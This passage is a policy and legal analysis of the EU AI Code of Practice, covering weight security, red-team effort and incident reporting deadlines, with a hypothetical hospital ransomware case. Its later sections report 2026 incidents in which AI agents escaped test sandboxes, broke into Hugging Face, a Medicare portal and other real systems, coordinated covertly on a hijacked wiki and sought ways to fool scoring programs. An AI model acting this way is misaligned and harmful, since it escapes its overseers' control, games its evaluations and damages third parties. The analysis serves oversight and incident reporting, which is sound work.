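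The exemption could remove Commitment 6 altogether for developers some way behind the frontier, since their newest model may already be weaker than a downloadable one when it is released. Article 55 of the AI Act has no such exemption, so those companies still need adequate cybersecurity, although they could point out that the Code treats their models as not worth stealing. That argument holds for the weights themselves, but an exempt model may share a network with a stronger one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

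### What outside reviewers can confirm

Outside review is the weakest part of Commitment 6. Appendix 4.5 lists regular independent reviews as a way to validate security "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the company is the first to judge whether it is. RAND requires external reviews from SL2 upward. The Model Report must include any available reports from outside security reviewers, subject to confidentiality. A company that had no outside evaluators for its model tests must explain why, but it does not have to explain why it had no outside security reviewers.

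The Code's leniency on verification is odd. In a separate study of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors, RAND identified verification as one of four elements critical to making companies comply, along with capable institutions, clear requirements and enforcement. The Code sets requirements and the AI Act provides for enforcement, but verification depends largely on what the company chooses to commission.

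These reviews provide only limited evidence of security. An auditor who certifies a company against a general security standard can confirm that it has certain controls and follows them, but not that those controls would stop ten professionals with €1 million from stealing the weights. Bug bounties, as Appendix 4.5 describes them, test public-facing systems, not the internal network.

A red team comes closest to a real test, but it usually puts in much less effort than the attacker could. If X hires four people for three weeks, they put in 12 person-weeks. Ten attackers working for four months put in about 170, so a red team that fails to get in has made only about 7% of the effort available to the Code's attacker. X can narrow the gap by giving the team a head start, such as an employee's laptop and password, and the designs of its systems. RAND's benchmark for SL3 similarly calls for an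 elite external team with substantial funding and access to design and code. X could also pay for a full-scale attempt. The attacker's total budget of €1 million is 0.01% of X's yearly turnover, although legitimate experts may charge more than criminals.

### What signatories claim

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) sets companies' published frameworks beside Commitment 6, making the companies' promises easier to compare. The frameworks date from 2025, and some companies have since replaced theirs.

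Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 recommended security in line with RAND's SL2 for models that give significant help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that can speed up AI research. SL2 is one level below what is needed to stop the outside attacker described in the Code. xAI claimed its security could stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing its model, which is close to the Code's minimum, but gave little detail that an outsider could check.

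Anthropic has published a report on its "ASL-3" protections, which aim to prevent theft of its models' weights and misuse of the models for catastrophic harm. When it activated them in May 2025, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to weights and limits on data leaving its secure systems. The protections were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning people with lasting access to systems that process the weights, or state operations aimed specifically at the company. Leaving out state operations may be compatible with the Code, depending on which attackers Anthropic expects. Leaving out sophisticated insiders is harder to reconcile with the Code's glossary, which gives "a senior member of the organisation's research team" as an example of an insider threat. Anthropic's Security Goal for the AI Office may well be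 broader than its public standard.

Outsiders cannot tell, because a signatory need not publish its Security Goal and can remove security details from its public summaries. CSET criticises the chapter's general lack of transparency. Some secrecy about security is justified, since a full list of defences and their gaps would help attackers. The speaker in *Security* could offer only a personal estimate because they knew of no public statement of the information. Companies could safely disclose more than they do, for example which RAND attacker class their Security Goal covers, the date of the last outside review, and whether the reviewer agreed that they had met the Goal. The AI Office can see the full Model Report, and the Commission has reportedly already asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models.

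### Whether the Code's attacker is still the right one

The Code, written in 2025, describes its outside attacker in terms of people, months and money. Those measures are less useful now. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network without human help, and the newer one typically did so for less than $200. The test was easier than a real theft because nobody was defending the network and a set-up error gave the models a head start. Still, €1 million would pay for several thousand such attempts.

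The glossary's wording can accommodate this change because the operation only has to be "roughly comparable" to ten professionals, so two amateurs with a capable model count if they can do the same work. The change affects how many people can mount such an attack and how often they can try. RAND's experts rated how likely a single operation was to succeed, and RAND warned that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If security measures stop 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, a single attack has a 1% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds is 63%. Real attempts are not independent, since they may all fail against the same well-built defence. This favours measures that remove whole routes to the weights over those that make each route harder.

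Defenders can also use AI to find flaws and watch for intruders. Many of RAND's SL3 measures, such as keeping weights in few places and giving few people access, work the same way whether the attacker is a person or a program. Defending against the attackers the Code describes is therefore still a sensible minimum for a company whose models are well behind the frontier. It is too little for the leading developers, who should read the Code's phrase "other expected threat actors" to include stronger attackers.

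X can test its security with its own model. Before each release, X's evaluators already measure how well the model can attack computer systems. They can also have the version with the fewest safeguards attack a sealed replica of X's own network, with dummy files in place of the weights. If the model reaches the dummy files, X has to strengthen its security before release, because customers may soon be able to try the same attack. If the model fails, X has learned only that this model did not find a way in with the tools and time it had.

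## Reporting a serious incident

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". These can include a death or a cyberattack to which a model contributed, even if nobody had stolen the model. Commitment 9 of the Code gives signatories between two and 15 days to send a first report, depending on the harm. Providers that have not signed have the same duty but no fixed deadlines, so they must judge for themselves what counts as undue delay.

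A signatory has to find incidents, decide which count as serious, work out when the reporting period starts, file a first report, keep it up to date and close the case. In a fictional example set in January 2027, criminals use an AI agent running on Provider X's model to break into a hospital group's network and encrypt its patient records.

### Finding incidents

Most of the harm that a model contributes to happens where its provider cannot see it, in another company's product or on a victim's computers. Measure 9.1, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, therefore requires signatories to review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users, and companies that modify the model or build on it, how to report an incident to the signatory or to the authorities. They must consider the monitoring methods that the Code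 lists for models on the market, such as feedback forms, anonymous reporting channels, searches of known malware for signs of misuse, and log analysis that protects users' privacy.

On Monday 18 January, X's monitoring flags an account for probing computer networks for weaknesses, and an analyst closes it for breaking the terms of use. The criminals have been inside the hospital group's network since 14 January, and on Thursday 21 January they encrypt the records. X's incident team reads about the attack in the press on Friday but has no reason to connect it with the closed account.

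On Tuesday 26 January, a security firm working for the hospitals writes to X's reporting address. The firm has found requests to X's model and an account number on a server the criminals used. On Wednesday, the incident team matches the number to the account it closed nine days earlier. Without a published reporting address, the firm might have spent days looking for someone to write to.

X could make the match only because it still had the account's logs. According to the chapter's tenth recital, the reason to collect information before an incident is that it may be scattered or overwritten by the time a company learns of one. The Code does not specify which logs to keep, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that regulators do so. A company that lets anyone download its model has no logs of other people's use and depends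 almost entirely on what outsiders tell it.

One event can also lead to two reports. If a recruitment tool based on X's model rejects large numbers of applicants because of their ethnicity, the software firm that sells the tool may have to report to a national authority under Article 73 of the Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, while X reports to the AI Office. Latham & Watkins advises companies that fall under both regimes to align the two processes where possible.

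### Deciding whether an event counts

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of several grave harms, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). The Code's deadlines do not follow that list of harms exactly.

| Harm | In Article 3(49)? | Code's deadline | Article 73 deadline for high-risk systems |
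|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | No | 5 days | None |
| Death of a person | Yes | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | Yes | 15 days | 15 days |

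The Code and Article 73 match in every row except the second, which suggests that the drafters took the scale from the Act and added the five-day class.

The legal effect of that addition is unclear, because under the Code's glossary the Act's definition prevails for any term that Article 3 defines, including "serious incident". A company could therefore argue that the five-day deadline only shortens the time allowed for reporting breaches that also cause one of the Act's harms, such as an attack that exposes a million people's medical records and so infringes data protection law. On that reading, it would not have to report a theft of model weights that has not yet caused such harm. The theft itself would probably not count as serious harm to property, because under the draft guidance that depends largely on whether the property can still serve its purpose, and copying the weights leaves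 the original intact.

The better reading is that signatories have promised to report serious breaches whether or not another harm follows. Measure 9.3 expressly includes cases in which an intruder, or the model itself, moves the weights out of secure storage. Such events rarely injure anyone straight away, so those words would have almost no effect if reporting required a further harm. On this reading, a signatory that kept quiet about a theft would be breaking the Code, though perhaps not the Act, and a non-signatory might have no duty to report it.

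The draft guidance does not settle this, because it expressly leaves out the duty on general-purpose models. It is still the best available guide to the Act's other terms, since both duties depend on the same definition:

- An incident causes a harm if the harm would probably not have happened in that form without it. The link can be indirect, as when a doctor relies on a wrong analysis of a scan.
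- Serious harm to health includes an injury that puts someone in hospital and a serious psychological illness.
- A disruption is irreversible if, for example, the operator has to rebuild physical infrastructure or has lost essential records that it cannot restore.
- An infringement of fundamental rights counts only if it interferes with them significantly and on a large scale.

The draft excludes harm caused by users' wrong or unexpected use of a system, but includes harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse. X could not call hacking unexpected, because its own evaluators test the model's hacking ability before every release.

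The attack on the hospitals is clearly a serious cybersecurity breach. It may also be a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but on 26 January nobody knows whether the hospitals' backups work. The draft guidance advises companies to file an initial report if they cannot tell within two days whether a disruption is irreversible. X therefore follows the two-day deadline.

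Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require reporting. Herbosch (2026) warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that some future incidents may not be reportable.

### When the deadline starts

Under Measure 9.3, the period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, not when the attack happens or first makes the news. X read about the attack on 22 January, but the period did not start that day because X did not know of any connection to its model.

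The duty to report also applies if a signatory suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model's involvement led to the harm, so X does not need proof that the model caused it. The Code gives no test for reasonable likelihood, but the phrase seems to set a lower bar than "probably". X treats a specific claim from a credible source as enough.

| What X could treat as awareness | Two-day deadline | Five-day deadline |
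|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 26 January: the security firm's email | Thursday 28 January | Sunday 31 January |
| Wednesday 27 January: the account number matches | Friday 29 January | Monday 1 February |
| Monday 8 February: X's investigation confirms that the agent wrote the attack code | Wednesday 10 February | Saturday 13 February |

X could defend the second date, because an outsider's claim may turn out to be wrong and X checked it within a day. X could not defend the third. By 27 January it knew that its model was involved and had good reason to suspect that the model had helped the attackers, so waiting for confirmation would leave the AI Office uninformed for almost two more weeks. X uses the first date, which gives it one day less to report but avoids a dispute over the date.

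The wording works badly if the suspicion comes late. Suppose X learns on day 0 that a hacker used its model, and only on day 8 that the hacker's target suffered a serious breach. On a literal reading, the five-day period began on day 0 and ended before X had anything to report. A sensible regulator would count from day 8. Signatories can also cite the Code's exception for "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define.

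The Code also does not specify whose knowledge of an incident starts the reporting period. X counts from when anyone on its 12-person incident team knows, because if only the executive board's knowledge counted, X could gain a week by waiting for the next board meeting. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a draft form for Article 73 reports, has separate boxes for the date a company detected an incident and the date it realised it had to report it. A long gap between the two would invite questions. X records both dates for its own reports.

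Measure 9.3 gives its deadlines in "days", whereas other parts of the chapter use "business days", for example when a signatory has to send the AI Office a new Framework. On a plain reading, weekends therefore count. If the deadlines were in business days, X's five-day deadline would move from 31 January to 2 February. The EU's general rules on time limits, set out in a 1971 regulation (No 1182/71), also count weekends, but a period that ends on a weekend runs on to the next working day, and any period of two days or more must include at least two working days. Under these rules, a two-day period that started on a Friday would end on the following Tuesday. It is unclear whether they apply to a voluntary code, so X would be unwise to rely on them, and its incident team works weekends.

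### The first report

Measure 9.2 lists nine items of information. The first seven belong in the initial report, and the other two can follow.

| | Information | X's entry on 28 January |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start and end dates | From 14 January, according to the security firm; still going on |
| 2 | Harm and victims | Patient records at four hospitals encrypted; state of the backups unknown; no known injuries |
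| 3 | Chain of events | The criminals used the agent to find a flaw in the hospitals' remote login software, then broke in and encrypted the records |
| 4 | Model involved | Name and version |
| 5 | Material on the model's involvement | Logs of the account; the security firm's email |
| 6 | The company's response | Account closed on 18 January; search for linked accounts under way |
| 7 | Recommendations to the authorities | Warn other hospitals that use the same login software |
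| 8 | Root cause analysis, including the model's inputs and outputs and any failure of safeguards | To follow: X does not yet know why the safeguards let these requests through |
| 9 | Related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses | To follow: X is looking for similar accounts |

X only has to report what it knows, and it notes any missing items in the report, as it does with the backups. The level of detail has to suit the severity of the incident, and X may have to remove some information, such as personal data, to comply with other EU laws.

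Item 7 is probably the most useful line in the report in this case, though it is easy to overlook. Other hospitals may run the same software, and a warning on 28 January would help them much more than a thorough analysis in April.

On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a template for serious incident reports. Its fields follow the information in Commitment 9, and providers can use it to show that they comply with Article 55(1)(c), according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) states that the Commission issued it as a PDF and a Word file and hopes it will make reports more consistent. Companies that have not signed the Code can also use it.

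The template has at least one odd omission, a field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal, remarks that one would expect such a field. The Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, issued some weeks earlier, has boxes for this. X types the status at the top of the first page, along with the dates on which it detected the incident and realised that it was reportable.

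X also has to decide who can file a report. The head of research is responsible for responding to serious incidents, but may have the most to lose from a report that X's safeguards failed. Getting approvals could easily use up the two days available. X therefore lets the leader of the incident team file a first report without anyone's permission, and sends copies to the head of research and the chief risk officer at the same time.

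Before X changes anything, it saves a copy of the model version and the safeguards that the criminals encountered. Article 73(6) bars providers of high-risk systems from altering a system in ways that could affect the investigation until they have told the authorities. The Code has no such rule, but a company that fixes a filter without saving the old version may never find out why that version failed.

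Lawyers may worry that a frank report will be used against the company. In the tenth recital, signatories recognise that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm act legal compares this with data protection law, where notifying a breach does not automatically lead to a penalty, but says it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold. That doubt is fair, because the recital does not stop the Commission from using a root cause analysis to conclude that the safeguards were inadequate under Article 55. GovAI proposes that regulators try out safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. Without one, a company has an incentive to be vague about the root cause analysis (item 8), which is the part others could learn most from.

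### Updating the report and closing the case

Until an incident is resolved, the signatory must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks after the first one. A new fact can also start a new deadline. On Tuesday 9 February, X learns from a police statement that a patient died on 23 January, after an ambulance had to take them to a more distant hospital. The link to X's model is indirect, but X has reason to suspect it. On a literal reading, the ten days for reporting a death would have run from 26 January and expired on 5 February, before X knew of the death. X instead counts from 9 February, which gives it until 19 February, and sends an update on 11 February.

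| Date in 2027 | What X does | Latest date under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 26 January | Receives the email and starts the count | |
| Thursday 28 January | Files the initial report | 28 January |
| Thursday 11 February | Reports the death | 19 February |
| Thursday 25 February | Sends an intermediate report: the hospitals have restored most records from backups | 25 February |
| Thursday 25 March | Sends an intermediate report: root cause found, new safeguards in testing | 25 March |
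| Wednesday 14 April | Puts the new safeguards into use and considers the incident resolved | |
| Friday 11 June | Files the final report with all nine items | Sunday 13 June |

The February update changes the classification, because the disruption is not irreversible if the hospitals can undo it. X was still right to file on 28 January, because it could not have known this then.

An incident is resolved once the signatory has adopted corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The final report is due within 60 days of that. X found that the criminals had split the attack into small requests that each looked like routine security testing, so it added a filter that checks a whole session at once. Closing the criminals' account would not have resolved the incident, since anyone could have opened another account and done the same.

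The signatory initially decides when an incident is resolved, and the Code sets no outer limit. A company can keep a case open for a year and send an update with little detail every four weeks. It can also declare the case resolved early, which ends the updates and allows up to 60 days without a report. The AI Office can object if it notices. X reduces the uncertainty by stating in its first intermediate report what it must finish before closing the case.

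If the same criminals had attacked a second hospital group in the same way on 30 January, X could have included that attack in the existing reports, as long as it met the first incident's deadlines. X keeps the whole file for at least five years.

### Near misses

The glossary defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. If X had closed the criminals' account on 13 January, the day before the break-in, the case would have been a near miss and X would have had no duty to report it.

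Under the Code, a signatory has to reassess its Framework without waiting for the yearly assessment if a near miss suggests that a model's systemic risks are not acceptable. The same applies to near misses with similar models, so a signatory cannot ignore one that a competitor has made public. Signatories also consider near misses when they list the risks that could stem from a model, and data on near misses can appear under item 9 of an incident report. The Code sets no deadline for reporting a near miss on its own, so the AI Office may learn of one only after a serious incident, unless it asks for the company's records.

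GovAI's brief recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident as an event that did or could have caused harm to people, property or the environment, which includes near misses. The argument for reporting them is strong because a near miss can reveal the same flaw as a disaster without harming anyone, and other developers could fix that flaw in their own models before someone exploits it.

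The objection to reporting near misses is that there would be too many reports. Under the Code's definition, every blocked request for help with malware could be a near miss, and a large developer may block thousands a day. The Commission makes a similar point about infringements of fundamental rights in its draft guidance, where it wants to spare authorities from receiving many reports that require no action. A raw count would also make the company that monitors most closely look the most dangerous, because it would find more near misses.

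A narrower duty would avoid most of this. Suppose X closed 400 accounts for attempted hacking last year, and in five cases the agent had already obtained a working password for the victim's network. X's safeguards worked as planned in the other 395 cases, but in these five they had failed, and only luck or an alert analyst prevented harm. Reporting the five would take X a few days a year and would have given the AI Office early notice of the trick that the criminals later used on the hospitals.

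### The deadlines in California and New York

A developer that sells in both the EU and the United States may also have to meet reporting deadlines in American state laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts the single 72-hour limit in New York's RAISE Act with the limits in California and the EU Code, which depend on severity. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

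New York's 72-hour limit is shorter than every deadline in the Code except the two days for critical infrastructure. If New York's law covered the hospital attack and the 72 hours also ran from the security firm's email, X would have to report there by 29 January, a day after its deadline under the Code.

Reporting deadlines apply only to incidents that the law covers. Under SB 53, the theft of model weights is reportable only if it leads to death or bodily injury, and misuse is generally reportable only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. An incident that killed one person and left four hospitals without records would probably not be reportable in California. GovAI notes that OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, but that according to California officials the breach did not meet the state's threshold.

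## The incidents of 2026 as a test of the reporting duty

The Provider X hospital attack is hypothetical, but four real cases from 2026 show how the reporting rules might work in practice. In each, AI agents at OpenAI or Anthropic used or broke into systems belonging to others, without a criminal directing them. The last column of the table applies the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, counted from the day the company knew of the incident. It assumes that the rules cover models in testing, which lawyers dispute.

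| Case | When it happened | Who noticed | When the company knew | Whom it told | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki (OpenAI) | From 24 May, for about two months | Outside researchers, who published on 4 September; possibly OpenAI staff earlier | Weeks before 5 September | The public on 5 September; the AI Office by 7 September | Probably none |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 8 to 13 July | Hugging Face, which disclosed a breach on 16 July; OpenAI's monitoring on 19 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July; the public on 21 July; EU authorities as well | 25 July |
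| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Anthropic, in a review of old test records | 24 July | The organisations from 27 July; the public on 30 July | 29 July |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June, Australian time | OpenAI, in a review of old records | By 12 August | The Australian agency on 10 September; the public by 24 September | 17 August, if the breach was serious |

### The German wiki

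According to a timeline that the programmer Simon Willison drew up from the outside researchers' report, OpenAI agents made test edits on one wiki on 11 May and began posting collections of links on DSEWiki, a dormant German site for software developers, on 24 May. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts over two months and used the site to pass messages to one another.

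OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, the day after the researchers published. It called the case misalignment, the industry's term for unintended behaviour by an AI. *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, a Reuters text in Citizen Digital, reports that OpenAI officials learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Fortune (2026) adds that the researchers saw signs that staff had noticed the agents and shut them down, which could mean OpenAI knew as early as July. The Next Web, by contrast, writes that none of the monitoring in place caught the agents.

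On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on the incident and that officials were talking to the company (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026). He said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan. He would not say when the report had arrived.

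The date of OpenAI's report matters more than anything else the Commission could have disclosed. If OpenAI learned of the wiki on 10 August, for example, a report on 14 August would have met even a five-day deadline. The weeks of public silence would not have broken the Code, which requires companies to report incidents to the AI Office, not to the public. A report on 6 September would have come 27 days after OpenAI knew, when anyone could already read about the agents online. The Commission may have had a reason to withhold the date, such as a pending investigation, but other companies would have learned more from it about what "without undue delay" means than from the remark about precision.

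Probably no deadline applied. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the case fits neither the Code's class for security breaches nor the one for serious harm. Posting on a site that anyone can edit may not be a security breach. The site was also dormant and its owner lost little, so the case would hardly count as serious harm to property under the Commission's draft guidance.

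To its credit, OpenAI filed a report anyway, but nobody has explained under which rule. In another case, the "RubyGems" security incident, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in touch with OpenAI, which had not sent a formal report. Outsiders cannot tell from these two cases what threshold OpenAI applies.

The more fundamental problem is the definition of a serious incident, which lists outcomes such as deaths and damage but leaves out what the model did. Loss of control is one of the systemic risks the Code is meant to address, and agents running a message board on a stranger's website for two months are a fairly clear early example. Yet nobody has to report such behaviour until it causes one of these outcomes. In September, OpenAI said that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment and promised a disclosure framework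 within weeks. It was right about the lack of a standard, but it could have published what it knew without one.

A rule based on conduct could close the gap by requiring a provider to report whenever its model acted without permission on a system the provider does not control. All four cases in the table would qualify, regardless of how much harm they did. The rule would also cover trivial cases, such as an agent leaving one stray comment on a forum, so it would need a short reporting form for those.

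### Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was meant to have no internet connection. Agents began escaping on 8 July and broke into production systems at Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 servers, took some internal data and credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories.

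Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They counted roughly 1,200 agents that found a way to exchange messages, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and seem to have been looking for clues about how to fool the scoring program.

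OpenAI acted quickly once it had connected the Hugging Face breach to its own agents. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about something that looked unrelated. On 20 July the two companies compared stolen credentials and found that they matched. OpenAI went public on 21 July, four days before the five-day deadline would have expired. Even if it should have suspected its own agents on 17 July, the deadline would have been 22 July.

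That speed was not obvious from Brussels. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that a trade association for small digital companies called Europe's response "silence". According to GovAI's brief, OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but such reports are confidential, so people outside the AI Office could not see whether it had received one.

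The harder question is what OpenAI knew before July. Its report gives these dates:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to a test in which agents were using a shared internal service to communicate, and advised that there was no need to stop the test.
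- On 5 July, after that service had crashed, responders discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and repaired the weaknesses they found.
- On 7 July, the cyberattack tests resumed. The leaders in charge of incident response had not grasped that agents were communicating, or what that meant.
- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* highlights that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment, a finding that may matter more in the long run.

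The discovery on 5 July came closest to a reportable event. If it was a serious cybersecurity breach, a report was due by 10 July, the day before agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI could reply that only its own test systems were affected, which would make the event a near miss. A near miss has no reporting deadline but can oblige a signatory to reassess its Framework. OpenAI restarted the tests two days after the discovery. Its staff also warned the maker of the faulty software, but they seem to have handled the event as a software flaw to repair, when it was also evidence about what the models would do if a task was impossible.

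The wiki may have been another missed sign. The Next Web notes that agents coordinated through a message board in both cases, and that OpenAI has not said whether it used the earlier case when investigating the later one. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a remark by an OpenAI employee, reported by Time, that contrasted the "big warning shot" outsiders saw with related incidents inside the company.

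A reporting duty that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident does little about signs like these, because a company that never connects them never becomes aware of the incident. The company's allocation of responsibility for systemic risk must therefore ensure that someone connects them. In response to the case, Provider X requires staff to report any sign that an agent has left its test environment to the incident team and the chief risk officer on the same day, and to stop the test until both agree to restart it. The engineer on call can stop a test alone. X expects a few false alarms a month, each interrupting testing for half a day.

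Nearly all the dates above come from OpenAI, and no outsider has checked what its managers knew and when. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts, so their account of what the agents did is good evidence. They did not examine how OpenAI investigated the breach or what it planned to change, and they focused on 7 to 13 July. Fortune criticised OpenAI for setting those limits and noted that the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the three researchers report that it removed nothing important beyond what they mention.

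### Two cases that surfaced in old records

Anthropic began looking for similar incidents two days after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs that could have involved internet access. In six of these runs, Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection open.

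In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model put harmful software online, and it ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. A third model stopped on its own once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. That distinction matters for fixing the problem, but the Code counts these events as break-ins whether the model or the test set-up was at fault.

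Anthropic started the review on 23 July, found all three incidents by 24 July, contacted the organisations on 27 July and published its post on 30 July. A five-day deadline counted from 24 July would have expired on 29 July. The post does not mention a report to any regulator. Anthropic may have reported to the AI Office separately, but if the post was the first notice, it came one day late.

The Medicare case took far longer. An OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards, working on a question about medical spending, got into a statistics portal of Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, so they are the best documented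 of the four cases.

The agent got into the Medicare portal early on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives the delay as 84 days, counting from 18 June, the date in America. In Australian time it was 83 days: OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least 29 more to notify Services Australia. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) reports the prime minister's criticism of the delay.

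OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The Code's staged reports are meant for this situation. By 12 August OpenAI could have filled in most of the seven items required in an initial report and added the root cause later.

The message also went to an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day. The recipients of a report can also add days of delay. Staff took almost 36 hours to read this message, confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September.

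It is unclear whether OpenAI owed the AI Office a report on the Medicare incident. Neither the Act's definition of a serious incident nor the Code's deadlines are limited to harm inside the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked both companies whether their other breaches affected organisations based in the EU, which suggests that location matters to it. If OpenAI did learn of the Medicare incident in August, its delay was the first known to begin after the Commission gained its power to fine, on 2 August. The incident would be a good test of what "undue delay" means if the victim were in the EU rather than in Canberra.

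### Who can notice

In both the Anthropic and Medicare incidents, the victims had not detected the incident themselves, which the Code's drafters may not have expected. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, and Services Australia learned of its breach from the email. In such cases the provider's own records may be the only evidence, and the incident goes unreported unless the provider searches them.

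Measure 9.1 mostly tells signatories to look outside the company, to the press, the police, researchers and users. That would have helped with the wiki and Hugging Face incidents, where outsiders published first, but it would not have found Anthropic's six runs among 141,006. A spot check of 1,000 runs would have had a 4% chance of including one of the six. Anthropic had to search every run, which took two days. Signatories could search all their test runs every month for any contact with addresses outside the company.

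OpenAI's public disclosure of the Hugging Face breach, rather than the reporting duty, led to the discovery of four more incidents. Anthropic started its search because of the disclosure, and OpenAI found the Medicare incident in its own review after the breach. A confidential report to the AI Office would have had the same effect only if the Office had warned other providers, and the Code does not set a deadline for the Office to do that.

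### Whether the Act covers models in testing

All of this assumes that the reporting duty applies. Under Article 2(8), the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before they go on the market or into service. Such work must still respect applicable EU law, and the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape from tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers say the exemption in Article 2(8) places testing outside the Act. A related argument is that Article 55 binds a company only for models on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The wording supports the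 lawyers' reading of Article 2(8), which names testing and makes no exception for tests that go wrong.

The argument does not cover every model involved. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, was also involved in the Hugging Face breach. One GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a production server, and others copied small amounts of protected data. If the model was already on sale in the EU when the tests ran, they were not "prior to" its release, and switching off its filters did not make it a different model. The same reasoning could apply to Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, the two named Claude models in Anthropic's incidents, depending on when each test took place. Nobody has said publicly which models were involved in the wiki incident or whether the exemption applies to it.

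The exception for real-world testing probably does not apply, even though the agents ended up in the real world. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data on whether the system complies, and an accidental escape is not a trial of that kind.

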